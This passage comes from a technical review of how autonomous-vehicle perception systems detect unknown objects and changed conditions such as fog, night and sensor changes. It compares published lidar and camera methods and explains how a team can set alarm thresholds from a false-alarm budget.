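For training, the method distorts half of the known objects that have at least five points. It rescales length, width and height separately, each by a factor that is between 0.1 and 0.5 with a probability of 80%, and between 1.5 and 3 otherwise. A car measuring 4.5 × 1.9 × 1.6 metres might become a slab of 1.4 × 3.8 × 0.6 metres.

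A small classifier then learns to separate distorted objects from ordinary ones. Its inputs are the feature vector at the centre of each box, the box's dimensions and position, and the class logits. The CenterPoint detector stays frozen, so its boxes and labels do not change. The classifier adds only about 2 milliseconds per scan.

Some distorted cars resemble trucks, so training on them can teach the classifier to flag real vehicles. In one case, it flagged a mail delivery truck. Kösel and colleagues consider this defensible because the truck looked unlike other trucks. Under the example specification, however, it would be a false alarm if the detector had labelled the truck correctly.

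### Comparing boxes with sentences in ALOOD

Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, published in March, need no outliers at all. Their method uses the text half of CLIP, the model trained on pairs of images and descriptions:

1. Write a sentence for each training object, such as "This object is a pedestrian", sometimes with its position and size.
2. Turn the sentence into a vector with CLIP.
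3. Train a small network to turn the object's lidar features and box into a vector v that points in a similar direction.
4. On the road, compare v with stored vectors t₁ to t_K for the K known classes.

The OOD score is

s = −‖v‖ · max cos(v, tₖ)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose a car's vector has length 10 and a best match of 0.6, while a cart's has length 5 and a best match of 0.5. The two matches are similar, but the scores are −6 and −2.5. Length helps because training produces long vectors mainly for known objects.

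| CenterPoint version | Score | FPR95 | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxels | Maximum softmax | 44.6% | 88.9% | 13.7% |
| Voxels | Distorted objects | 37.0% | 89.0% | 24.7% |
| Voxels | ALOOD | 37.3% | 90.2% | 21.5% |
| Pillars | Maximum softmax | 46.0% | 90.4% | 19.3% |
| Pillars | Distorted objects | 66.7% | 84.2% | 10.2% |
| Pillars | ALOOD | 38.8% | 91.2% | 24.7% |

*nuScenes. FPR95 counts known objects as positive; AP counts unknown ones as positive.*

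Training on distorted objects works well with voxel-based detectors but does worse than plain softmax with pillar-based ones. ALOOD works with both, so it is the safer choice for a team that may change its detector.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from language. With lidar features alone, ALOOD's FPR95 was 47.7%, worse than softmax. Adding the box's position and size reduced it to 37.3%. The paper does not compare ALOOD with a version trained on the same inputs without text.

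### How many unknown objects get a box

All of these figures leave out objects for which the detector drew no matching box. In *HD-OOD3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024) found that their CenterPoint detector drew a matching box for only 12.9% of the unknown objects in nuScenes and about a quarter of those in Argoverse 2, a dataset with denser scans.

A score with an FPR95 of 37% flags 63% of the unknown objects that the detector boxes, or about 8% of all unknown objects in nuScenes. This estimate is rough because the studies matched boxes to objects differently.

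Stricter rules can make a method look better by excluding difficult objects. On Argoverse 2, Soum-Fontez and colleagues varied the minimum confidence and the maximum distance between the centres of a box and its object:

| Minimum confidence | Maximum distance | Unknown objects counted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 m | 26.2% | 88.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 m | 11.7% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 7.6% | 93.6% |

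The strictest setting has the highest AUROC but covers fewer than one unknown object in 12.

Soum-Fontez and colleagues report that open-set 3D detection, which adds an "unknown" class to the detector, reduces accuracy on known classes. Their own method keeps the detector frozen and trains a second network to score its boxes, which also preserves the original label. They compared several sources of training outliers:

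| Source of outliers | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Features with random noise | 66.5% | 3.7% |
| Pasted 3D models, such as chairs and lamps | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Blends of two known objects | 72.1% | 7.4% |
| Distorted known objects | 77.2% | 6.3% |
| Confident boxes without a known-class label | 81.9% | 8.8% |
| Real unknown objects with labels | 86.8% | 20.0% |

*Argoverse 2. AP counts unknown objects as positive.*

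The best practical source of unknown objects for training the second network is the five most confident boxes in each scan that overlap no labelled known object. Kösel and colleagues point out in *ALOOD* that this works only if the training scans contain unknown objects and the detector finds them. These boxes also cannot teach the second network about objects that never get a box.

Even the version trained on real labels has an AP of only 20.0% on scans with an unknown object, and 12.6% on all scans. Soum-Fontez and colleagues consider current performance far from what a deployed robot would need.

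### LS-VOS and boxes around nothing

Detectors also draw boxes where there is no object of a known class, such as a box labelled "pedestrian" around roadside bushes. In *LS-VOS*, Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023) aim to identify these false detections, which could make a vehicle brake suddenly.

Their method adapts VOS, which creates virtual outliers from camera features. An autoencoder first compresses the features of a known object into a shorter vector z. The method adds noise and decompresses the result:

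outlier = decode(z + β(α + u))

Here u contains random numbers between 0 and 1, α sets the minimum amount of noise, and β sets the noise scale. Small noise produces outliers that closely resemble known objects, while large noise produces obvious ones. A branch added to the detector learns to separate correct boxes from virtual outliers and real ghost boxes.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of correct boxes, the share of wrong boxes accepted fell from 32.3% to 26.5% on KITTI and from 40.1% to 32.8% on Waymo, a larger driving dataset. The autoencoder contributes little, since the original VOS reached 28.4% on KITTI and plain random noise reached 29.0%. Training also made the detector's confidence less accurate, raising its average calibration error from 0.28 to 0.35.

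These results do not show that LS-VOS finds unknown objects. Piroli and colleagues count any box as an outlier if it overlaps a labelled object too little, so the category includes poorly placed boxes around real cars. It would also include a box around an unlabelled ladder, so a vehicle that deletes every flagged box to avoid braking for bushes would delete the ladder too.

### Classifying objects by danger

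Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, replace object classes with two labels, "harmful" and "harmless". The label depends on position, not on whether the detector has recognised the object. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies in a danger zone ahead of the vehicle, which turns with the steering angle and has the length

length = 2 × speed + minimum safe distance

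with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. The detector combines a camera and a lidar and also receives the speed and steering angle.

The team tested it in a driving simulator with 11 types of object absent from training, including hay bales, mailboxes and cardboard boxes. Mean average precision was 71% for unseen harmful objects and 74% for familiar ones. When boxes predicted on background also counted as errors, precision fell to 65% for unseen harmful objects and from 73% to 35% for unseen harmless ones.

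The small gap between familiar and unseen objects is an encouraging sign that a detector can find objects without classifying them. But the training data already included many other static props, and simulated scans are cleaner than real ones. The danger label adds less, because the planning software can calculate whether a box lies in the vehicle's path. A label based only on position also doesn't distinguish a shopping bag from a steel container.

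The formula would need adjusting for the example vehicle. At 50 km/h, the zone extends 28 metres plus the minimum safe distance. With a minimum of 5 metres, it would end 33 metres ahead, but the vehicle needs 39 metres to stop.

### Disagreement between camera and lidar

A camera can recognise small objects that return too few laser points, while a lidar can reveal that something has the wrong shape. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle that compares the two. Its camera network labelled a poster of a truck as a truck, but its lidar network found no vehicle there, so the system recorded the scene for retraining. The disagreement was useful here, but one scene is not enough to tell how often such alarms are right.

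Camera and lidar detectors also disagree about many ordinary objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes scenes and checked which of them found each of 187,544 known objects.

| Distance | Camera only | Lidar only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 10.4% | 13.5% | 70.9% | 5.2% |
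| 10–30 m | 11.3% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 7.7% | 26.9% | 30.2% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 3.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 58.3% |
| All | 8.6% | 22.4% | 37.8% | 31.2% |

An alarm triggered whenever the two detectors disagree would go off for 31% of known objects, but not for another 31% that both detectors missed. The share of objects that only the camera detector found also varied by type: it was 16.8% for traffic cones and 2.9% for trucks.

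Cao and colleagues did not test unknown objects or false detections, but their results suggest where a disagreement between the detectors is more informative. Both detectors found 89% of cars within 30 metres that had at least 50 laser points, so a missed detection of such a car is unusual. A camera-only detection is normal for a pedestrian or cone with fewer than five points.

*Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (Bogdoll, Sartoris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether disagreement between two lidar models could flag real unusual objects. Both models classified points as moving or static, but one had learned from human labels and the other from movement between scans. To check the results, the team labelled the lidar points of unusual objects in the CODA dataset. Disagreement had a precision of 13% and a recall of 26%, so about seven in eight flagged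 points were not on an unusual object. The approach also fails when both models make the same mistake.

A monitor that compares only two sources cannot identify which one is wrong. A third sensor, such as radar, can help, though radar may miss a small wooden or plastic object. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) compares lidar, camera, radar and their combined output in pairs on a simulated vehicle to diagnose missed, misplaced and misclassified obstacles.

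For the example vehicle, disagreement is better suited to choosing recordings for review than to triggering the brakes. A narrower rule may be worth testing as an alarm, such as one that triggers when a compact group of lidar points stands above the road in an area the camera network labels only as road.

### Where a fallen ladder can disappear

Suppose a folded stepladder, 15 cm high, lies across the lane 40 metres ahead. The vehicle has a 128-beam lidar like the one used for STU and a voxel-based CenterPoint detector. The ladder can be lost at any of these points:

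1. **Laser beams.** At this distance, the ladder may lie between two beams and return no points.
2. **Grid.** Soum-Fontez and colleagues used voxels 20 cm high. In a grid like theirs, points on the ladder can share a voxel with points on the road, and the combined features may resemble uneven asphalt.
3. **Box prediction.** The detector may find no peak above its confidence threshold, which makes the ladder an ignored object.
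4. **Overlap removal.** If someone is bending down to pick up the ladder, the detector may keep only the person's box.
5. **OOD score.** The ladder may get a box with the label "barrier" and a score below the threshold.
6. **Ghost filter.** Software that deletes suspicious boxes may remove the ladder because it matches no known class.
7. **Sensor fusion.** If the camera network labels the ladder as road, a rule that trusts the camera for objects with few points may discard the lidar detection.
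8. **Path check.** A danger zone that ends 33 metres ahead excludes the ladder until the vehicle is too close to brake gently.

A better OOD score helps only at step 5. The team should therefore log each staged obstacle's point count, the highest confidence near it, and every box before and after filtering. If most obstacles disappear at step 3, lowering the confidence threshold is a sensible first experiment. The team can also run a pointwise detector, such as Neural Distribution Prior from Li and colleagues, alongside the box detector. It bypasses steps 3 to 5 but still needs lidar points on the ladder.

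## Separating changed conditions from new objects

The example specification requires an object alarm that ignores fog, darkness and new models of bus, and a separate warning for changed conditions. Many detectors compute only one unfamiliarity score, and fog can raise it across the whole street. A vehicle that relies on such a score may then report obstacles everywhere and fail to distinguish a real one from the false ones.

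### How fog changes a pixel score

In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) measured this effect on PEBAL, one of the detectors trained with pasted outliers. They added synthetic fog, colour changes or blur to the 30 public images of Fishyscapes Static. The streets and objects stayed the same, so any difference in the results comes from the conditions. The last two columns show results with their remedy, ATTA.

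| Change to the images | AP, PEBAL | FPR95, PEBAL | AP, with ATTA | FPR95, with ATTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.08% | 1.52% | 93.61% | 1.15% |
| Blur | 89.46% | 2.07% | 90.73% | 1.71% |
| Colour | 81.93% | 6.26% | 87.43% | 2.91% |
| Fog | 1.58% | 91.82% | 79.98% | 3.48% |
| Random mix | 57.02% | 97.17% | 87.14% | 2.94% |

*FPR95 counts unknown pixels as positive. In the mix, each image has a 50% chance of each change.*

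Fog causes nearly all of the drop in detection performance. PEBAL's AUROC in fog was 48%, so an unknown pixel was about as likely to score below an ordinary pixel as above it. PEBAL's AP is much better on the random mix than on fog alone, probably because about half of the images in the mix have no fog and PEBAL still detects the objects in those. Simple output scores are no more reliable, as the FPR95 of maximum softmax rose from 24% to 100% in the mix.

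Some of these alarms were justified, because the network did mislabel many ordinary pixels. Its average accuracy per known class fell from 98% to 72% in the mix. But when a detector flags 97% of the ordinary scene, the vehicle cannot use its output to decide where to steer.

### Monitors for whole images

A condition warning doesn't need to locate anything, so it can use one score per image. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, argue that an image-level monitor should run alongside a pixel detector. The monitor makes one decision per image instead of two million, and it can warn when the pixel scores are unreliable. They illustrate the need for this monitor with false alarms from Mask2Anomaly at night and on wet roads.

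Their monitor never looks inside the driving network. It works in three steps:

1. Run the Cityscapes training images through the image half of a large pretrained model, which turns each image into one feature vector.
2. Fit a model of where these vectors lie.
3. Score each new image by how poorly it fits that model.

The simplest version of step 2 averages the cosine similarity between a new vector and all training vectors. The other versions compare the new vector with the mean training vector, draw a boundary around the training vectors, or fit a Gaussian mixture or a normalising flow. The pretrained models were CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions.

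The best combination was Grounding DINO with a flow, but Grounding DINO's features work well only with a suitable density model. With average similarity, the larger Grounding DINO network wrongly accepted 47% of images from Lost and Found, compared with 32% with a mixture and 16% with a flow. CLIP's largest convolutional network did worst with a flow, wrongly accepting 37%, compared with 24% with average similarity and 23% with a mixture.

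The next table gives the flow results for changed conditions. FPR95 here is the share of changed images that the monitor accepts as normal when it accepts 95% of ordinary images.

| Condition | Grounding DINO, Swin-B | Grounding DINO, Swin-T | CLIP, RN50x64 | DINOv2, ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 42% | 67% | 83% |
| Heavy synthetic fog | 0% | 2% | 21% | 54% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 7% | 47% | 80% |
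| Synthetic drops on the lens | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 13% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 8% | 23% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 34% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 7% | 3% | 28% |

The four real conditions come from ACDC, a dataset that pairs each bad-weather image with a clear-weather image of the same place. For these rows, Keser and colleagues used ACDC's clear images as the reference instead of Cityscapes. This kept the monitor from succeeding only by detecting a different camera or country, but it also means the real and synthetic rows are not directly comparable.

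Strong changes in conditions are easier to detect than mild ones. The Grounding DINO monitors miss about 40% of images in light fog and almost none in heavy fog. They miss about a third of the rain images, most of which show wet roads after rain rather than falling rain. Whether these misses are failures depends on how well the driving network performs on wet roads.

How strange an image looks is a poor guide to how much the condition harms accuracy. *Generalize or Detect?* reports results for a DeepLabv3+ network trained to be robust to changed conditions. Its mIoU on ACDC was 75% in fog, 61% in rain, 58% in snow and 30% at night. The larger Grounding DINO monitor flags 92% of fog images but 65% of rain images, even though the network is more accurate in fog. The scenes differ between conditions, which may explain part of the gap in accuracy. Accuracy still needs to be measured on labelled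 recordings, as the specification requires.

DINOv2 is the weakest monitor of the three in most rows, although its features work very well for segmentation. One likely reason is that its features barely change in fog, which helps a network keep labelling cars correctly but gives a monitor little to detect. DINOv2's training images also included Cityscapes and ACDC.

### Scores from the driving network

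Keser and colleagues also tested seven existing scores on a DeepLabv3+ network trained on Cityscapes. The four test sets covered real obstacles, inpainted objects, heavy fog and drops on the lens. The energy score had an AUROC of 49% to 50% on all four and accepted at least 97% of the OOD images in each set as in-distribution. Entropy did slightly better, with an AUROC between 60% and 70%.

These figures are consistent with energy's better results as a pixel score. A score for the whole image combines the values of about two million pixels, so an obstacle covering a few hundred of them has little effect on an average.

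GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, shows why a single ranking of detectors can mislead. Its AUROC was 98% for heavy fog and 99% for drops on the lens, but only 45% for objects inpainted into Cityscapes images. It is therefore a poor general-purpose detector but a promising way to warn of changed conditions, since such a warning should ignore a single strange object. Its AUROC of 80% on Lost and Found may partly reflect that dataset's different streets rather than its unusual objects.

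The same doubt applies to the monitors based on pretrained models. When one flags a Lost and Found image, the cause could be the obstacle or the car park around it. The larger Grounding DINO network accepted only 2% of images in which objects were inpainted and the street was left unchanged. However, the smaller one accepted 20% and CLIP accepted 43%, and inpainting can itself leave traces in the image. Testing the monitors on images of the same streets without obstacles would settle the question.

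Speed is less of an obstacle. On a data-centre graphics card, the larger Grounding DINO encoder processed 16 full-size images a second and the smaller one 27. The specification allows two seconds for a condition warning, so the vehicle does not need to score every frame. It should also require several high scores within that time before it issues a warning. Otherwise, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, a camera running at 17 frames a second would cause about 50 false warnings a minute.

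### A new country as a test of benign novelty

The roads, traffic and some objects in the Indian Driving Dataset differ from those in Cityscapes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images, both Grounding DINO monitors with a flow accepted 0% of the Indian images, rounded to the nearest percent.

To test whether this unfamiliarity predicted errors, Keser and colleagues ranked the Indian images by their score and discarded the most unusual ones. They then measured how well the three networks, all trained on Cityscapes, segmented the rest.

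| Images kept | mIoU, ResNet-50 | mIoU, ResNet-101 | mIoU, MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58% | 45.85% | 34.22% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73% | 46.81% | 35.40% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86% | 48.35% | 36.59% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38% | 50.52% | 38.36% |

Accuracy rises at every step, so the score contains information about errors. But discarding three quarters of the images adds only 4 to 6 points, whereas replacing MobileNetV3 with ResNet-101 adds almost 12 points without discarding any. The test also treats every discarded image as solved, but on the road a human driver or a backup system would have to handle three quarters of the journey.

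The new conditions in India are only partly harmless. Networks of this kind often reach about 80% on Cityscapes, so a warning on arrival would be correct. Once the vehicle is there, the warning would stay on for every image, including those that the network labels fairly well, because the score detects unfamiliar scenes reliably but labeling errors only weakly.

Developers who expand to a new city could add ordinary images from that city to the monitor's reference set, which should stop the constant warning. They should first measure the driving network's accuracy there, because the warning may be justified.

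### Adapting the network to each image

ATTA, short for "anomaly-aware test-time adaptation", is designed to remove the effect of changed conditions before looking for new objects. It adjusts the network slightly for each image and then restores the original.

The first stage uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales features with a mean and a variance learned in training. Fog shifts the features, so the stored values no longer fit. ATTA compares the feature statistics of the current image with the stored ones in every such layer and converts the total difference into a probability P that the conditions have changed. It then mixes the two sets of statistics:

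new mean = P · mean of this image + (1 − P) · training mean

The variance follows the same rule. If a feature averaged 0 in training and averages 3 in a foggy image with P = 0.9, the layer subtracts 2.7 instead of 0. On a clear day, P is close to 0, so almost nothing changes.

ATTA's selectivity matters even when scenes closely resemble the training data, as in the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images. On these images, an older method that always uses the current image's statistics raised PEBAL's FPR95 from 4.8% to 29.4%. With ATTA, it was 4.5%.

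In the second stage, ATTA fits two overlapping normal distributions to the image's OOD scores. It treats pixels that clearly belong to the lower-scoring group as known and those that clearly belong to the higher-scoring group as unknown, and ignores the rest. It then takes one training step that makes the network more confident about both groups. On RoadAnomaly, the first stage alone raised PEBAL's AP from 45% to 56%, and both stages together raised it to 59%.

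Adding ATTA to PEBAL raised its AP on the obstacle track from 5.0% to 76.5%, which suggests that PEBAL had failed there more because of unfamiliar surroundings than unfamiliar obstacles. Its mean F1 rose from 5.5% to 36.6%, still less than half of UNO's.

A vehicle would face several difficulties with this method:

- **Empty roads.** The second stage assumes that the upper group of scores contains unknown objects. On a street without any, that group could consist of ordinary pixels, and the training step would then strengthen a false alarm.
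- **Delay.** Processing time on an older graphics card rose from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds per image. At 50 km/h, the extra 1.5 seconds add 21 metres to a stopping distance of 39. Reusing P from earlier frames cut the extra time to 0.3 seconds, or about 4 metres.
- **Network design.** The first stage needs batch normalisation, which many transformer backbones lack.
- **Tuning.** Gao and colleagues chose ATTA's settings on the artificially changed images, so the large gains in fog are partly results on its own tuning data. The obstacle-track result is better evidence.

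ATTA also improves simpler scores less, and on Fishyscapes Lost and Found it slightly worsened the FPR95 of the energy score, from 41.8% to 43.3%. The team could test P, which ATTA already computes, as a warning of changed conditions that needs no second network.

### Training with changed conditions and new objects together

Another approach is to train the network to distinguish changed conditions from new objects. *Generalize or Detect?*, by Gao and colleagues, shows that training only for robustness to changed conditions or only for detecting new objects can harm the other goal. Outlier-trained networks raise false alarms on recoloured cars and changed clothing, and the paper found that networks trained for robustness tended to give unknown objects low anomaly scores.

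They measured both robustness to changed conditions and detection of new objects on ACDC-POC, 200 images that de Jorge and colleagues made by inpainting unknown objects into ACDC's scenes. The mIoU on known classes measures how well the network still labels them in bad conditions.

| Training | AP | FPR95 | Known-class mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.92% | 55.50% | 46.89% |
| Rule-based image changes | 2.09% | 72.79% | 48.60% |
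| RobustNet | 4.39% | 62.65% | 47.41% |
| PEBAL | 20.67% | 14.35% | 45.59% |
| RPL | 77.84% | 1.20% | 46.35% |
| Outliers and rule-based changes | 80.65% | 1.30% | 46.76% |
| Full method | 82.41% | 1.01% | 54.12% |

*All use DeepLabv3+. FPR95 counts unknown pixels as positive.*

Rule-based changes, which alter colour, contrast or sharpness by fixed rules, improved known-class accuracy but nearly halved AP. RobustNet, which suppresses features that vary with image style, raised AP slightly but flagged more ordinary pixels at 95% recall. The initial AP of 4% was already too low to be useful, so the higher FPR95 for both methods is the clearer sign of harm.

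**Generated images.** The full method creates training images that contain both kinds of change:

1. Paste the outline of an unknown object into the label map of a Cityscapes image.
2. Let ControlNet, an add-on that makes an image generator follow a given layout, draw the whole scene from that map. A text prompt sets the place, time, weather and type of object.
3. Outline the new object with Segment Anything and discard the image if the overlap with the intended outline is below 0.7. Also discard it if a segmentation network confidently recognises a known class there.

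The generator redraws the whole scene, so cars get new colours and pedestrians get new clothes along with the new weather. Pasting or inpainting one object leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so a network can learn to treat anything different as unknown.

**A relative loss.** Most outlier losses push unknown pixels towards a fixed score. This method compares scores instead. Let u be the OOD score of an unknown pixel, a known pixel in the original image or a known pixel in the redrawn one. With the margins used for DeepLabv3+, two parts of the loss are

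max(0, 10 − (u_unknown − u_original)) and max(0, 5 − (u_unknown − u_redrawn))

A third part penalises known pixels in the redrawn image for scoring higher than those in its original.

Suppose an armchair scores 8, an ordinary car scores 0, and the same car scores 6 when it is orange and in fog. The first two parts of the loss are then 2 and 3. A loss that required only a high score for the armchair might be satisfied, but this one also pushes down the orange car's score. If that score falls to 3, the second part becomes zero.

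Training has two stages. In the first, a small added layer learns the OOD score while the rest of the network stays frozen. In the second, the features adapt as well, and the network also learns to label known classes. Because the generated images can contain drawing errors, the known-class training skips the 20% of their pixels with the highest segmentation loss.

Replacing the relative loss with a fixed-target one lowered AP on ACDC-POC from 82.4% to 75.7%. The images alone are not enough either. When Gao and colleagues added them to RPL's training data but kept its training method the same, FPR95 on the public images of SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track rose from 7% to 24%.

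Compared with simple outlier training plus rule-based changes, the full method adds less than two points of AP on ACDC-POC but more than seven points of known-class mIoU. It mainly helps the network label ordinary things there better in bad weather. The AP gain also warrants some caution because versions of the same image generator produced both the training and test objects.

MUAD, a set of simulated scenes that vary in weather and in the appearance of individual objects, avoids that overlap. AP on MUAD rose from 21.0% with the simpler combination to 36.1%, which suggests that redrawn objects help most when known objects look unusual. FPR95 was still 18.7%, and RobustNet had a slightly better known-class mIoU (32.2% compared with 31.3%). On the real obstacle track, a Mask2Former version with the small ResNet-50 backbone reached an AP of 95.3%, but its F1 of 69% was no better than Mask2Anomaly's.

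Night images remain difficult, even though the method raised known-class mIoU on those in ACDC-POC to 35%, from 24% with RPL. In fog, it scored 69%, slightly below RPL's 71%. Image generation is also weak at distant scenes and small objects, and the example vehicle's 9-pixel obstacle is one such object.

### Results of the BRAVO challenge

With nearly 100 submissions, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) could test whether networks that are robust to changed conditions are usually also good at detecting new objects, as they would be if the two were one skill. The challenge used ACDC, SegmentMeIfYouCan and four versions of Cityscapes altered with raindrops, lens flare, inpainted objects, or odd backgrounds in place of road and sidewalk.

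Each submission received one score for labelling known classes and estimating confidence, and another for detecting unknown objects. The correlation between the two scores was −0.05, so one did not predict the other.

Two versions of the same large DINOv2 network show how far they can diverge. One had a single linear layer on top and the other a Mask2Former decoder.

| Version | Known-class mIoU | Mislabelled pixels accepted | Ordinary pixels flagged |
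|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 77.6% | 37.6% | 15.3% |
| Mask2Former | 78.2% | 63.6% | 4.5% |

*The third column applies when the network accepts 95% of correctly labelled pixels, the fourth when it finds 95% of unknown pixels.*

Mask2Former is much better at detecting unknown objects, but its confidence is a much worse indicator of mistakes on known ones. A team that chooses it to detect unknown objects should therefore not also use its confidence to decide whether the labels are reliable in bad weather.

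The overall ranking used the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is closer to the lower score than a simple average would be. The Mask2Former version scored 49.7 on known classes and 92.1 on unknown objects, for an overall score of 64.5. The winning entry, a smaller DINOv2 network with a linear layer, scored 69.8 and 88.1, for an overall score of 77.9.

Teams could also train on up to seven driving datasets instead of Cityscapes alone, but the best entry in that track scored only 62.6. The extra street images did not make up for differences in the pretrained model and design, though no team compared the winning network trained with and without them. The winner may also have benefited from DINOv2's pretraining data, which included unlabelled ACDC images.

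BRAVO mostly tests changed conditions and new objects in separate images. Its inpainted objects appear in clear Cityscapes scenes, and its ACDC images have no added objects. ACDC-POC therefore better covers cases that combine the two, such as an armchair in fog.

### Camera faults

The condition warning should also catch a scratched lens or a noisy sensor, and a detector for such faults should ignore what the image shows. Viviers and colleagues built one called CovariateFlow. It first blurs the image slightly, which keeps the broad shapes, and subtracts the result from the original, which leaves edges, fine texture and noise. A normalising flow then learns

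log p(fine detail | blurred image)

The condition matters because noise varies with brightness, so the same grain can be normal in one part of an image and suspicious in another. Since the flow does not have to model cars and buildings, it needs fewer than a million parameters. The final score combines likelihood with typicality, so it can detect unusually smooth images as well as noisy ones.

CovariateFlow accurately detected added noise, blur and similar changes in general photographs, but streets have their own fine detail. If trained on other roads, it could flag leaves, gravel and wet asphalt as faults. Testing it with dirt on the lens, motion blur and a few dead pixels, on both familiar and unfamiliar surfaces, would show whether it can distinguish faults from new textures.

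### Changes of lidar sensor

Darkness hardly affects a lidar, but switching to a different lidar can affect a network more than bad weather affects a camera. In *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving*, Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette (2022) trained six networks on SemanticKITTI's 64-beam scans and tested them on other data. They measured accuracy on known classes, not OOD scores.

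The cleanest comparison uses the same lidar scans with and without every second beam. Removing those beams lowered the mean intersection over union (mIoU) of CENet, which turns each scan into a flat image, from 58.8% to 39.1%. The mIoU of SRUNet, which works on small blocks of space, fell only from 58.6% to 54.0%.

A second comparison used two sensors that recorded the same streets at the same time. SRUNet's mIoU was 44.2% with a rotating 64-beam lidar and 22.2% with a forward-facing lidar that has a different scan pattern and range. For Cylinder3D, the network that several of the older lidar OOD methods use, the figures were 18.4% and 6.5%.

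Intensity, the strength of the returning light, is also unreliable because it depends on the sensor and even its software version. Without intensity as an input, Cylinder3D lost 6 points on SemanticKITTI but gained 8 on scans from a Chinese campus. A team that expects to change its lidar should consider removing intensity too, although it may help distinguish cardboard from asphalt.

If a new sensor makes a network mislabel ordinary road, it will probably change the OOD scores of that road too. Developers can check this easily by deleting half of the beams from their own obstacle-free scans and counting the new alarms. Checking the effects of weather requires real recordings. Snowflakes and spray can return points above the road, and a detector trained on raised patches might flag them as objects. The rain and snow scenes in DriveOSS are good for testing this.

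### A test grid

To distinguish changed conditions from new objects, the team needs recordings in which only one thing changes at a time. It can drive the same stretch of road in clear daylight and again in wet, foggy or dark conditions, each time with and without a staged obstacle in the same position. Using the same road rules out location as the cause of any difference in the results.

| Scene | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
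|---|---|---|
| Known objects only | No alarm of either kind | Condition warning if measured accuracy is below the limit; no object alarm |
| Unknown object in the path | Object alarm only | Object alarm, plus the condition warning if accuracy is below the limit |

The object alarm should depend only on whether the object is new, and the condition warning only on whether conditions have changed. Known objects should include some that look unusual, such as a person in costume and a car in a colour missing from the training data. All thresholds stay at the values chosen for clear weather.

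Suppose the object alarm goes off in the following shares of 100 passes:

| Scene | Clear day | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 2% | 45% |
| Known objects with an unusual look | 12% | 50% |
| Unknown obstacle | 80% | 85% |

*Invented results.*

Fog triggers alarms by itself, so the gap between obstacles and ordinary traffic shrinks from 78 points to 40, even though the detector seems to improve in fog if one looks only at the last row. Selective normalisation, as in ATTA, is a reasonable first remedy for the fog-induced alarms in the right-hand column. The 12% on a clear day is a separate problem, and training images with redrawn cars and clothing are more likely to reduce it.

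## Setting the alarm threshold and judging the safety gain

Developers must choose a threshold to turn an OOD score into an alarm. Thresholds in the benchmarks are set using test labels, but Shoeb and colleagues note that developers often lack enough labelled unknown objects to calibrate a score. Recordings of ordinary driving are easy to get, so a team can start by deciding how many false alarms it will accept.

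### From a false-alarm budget to a threshold

At 10 frames a second, a vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour. One false alarm per 1,000 frames therefore means 36 an hour.

| Ordinary frames with a false alarm | False alarms per hour | Distance between them at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 28 m |
| 1% | 360 | 140 m |
| 0.1% | 36 | 1.4 km |
| 1 in 36,000 | 1 | 50 km |
| 1 in 360,000 | 0.1 | 500 km |

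The first row matches the threshold behind many published results, which accepts 95% of ID inputs. For the example vehicle, the team can set its own threshold as follows:

1. Record ordinary drives on the vehicle's own roads, by day and night and in bad weather, and check that no unknown object lies in the path.
2. For each frame, note the highest score of any region in the path that is large enough to trigger an alarm.
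3. Choose the threshold that only the permitted share of frames exceeds.
4. Count the false alarms on other drives, which played no part in step 3.
5. Run the staged obstacles with the threshold fixed, and measure how many the detector finds.

Step 4 gives a realistic value for X in the specification, and step 5 gives one for Y. The team should split the data by whole drives, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

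Confirming a low false alarm rate takes many hours of driving. If T hours of driving produce no false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/T per hour at 95% confidence. Showing that false alarms occur less than once in 10 hours therefore takes 30 hours without one.

Fitting a curve to the scores can reduce the amount of data needed. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) fits a gamma distribution to reconstruction errors from normal driving, then reads off the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate ε:

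θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F is the cumulative distribution. The paper's example uses ε = 0.01, which would mean 360 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second. Much lower rates depend on the far end of the curve, where there is little data to check the fit. With a normal distribution, for example, underestimating the spread by 10% increases false alarms by about 80% at a target of 1 in 100, but almost eightfold at 1 in 360,000.

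### Waiting for several frames

Requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames would easily meet a strict false alarm budget if errors were independent between frames. A false alarm rate of 0.001 per frame would then fall to 0.001³, or one in a billion. That is one false alarm in about 27,800 hours, or more than three years of continuous driving.

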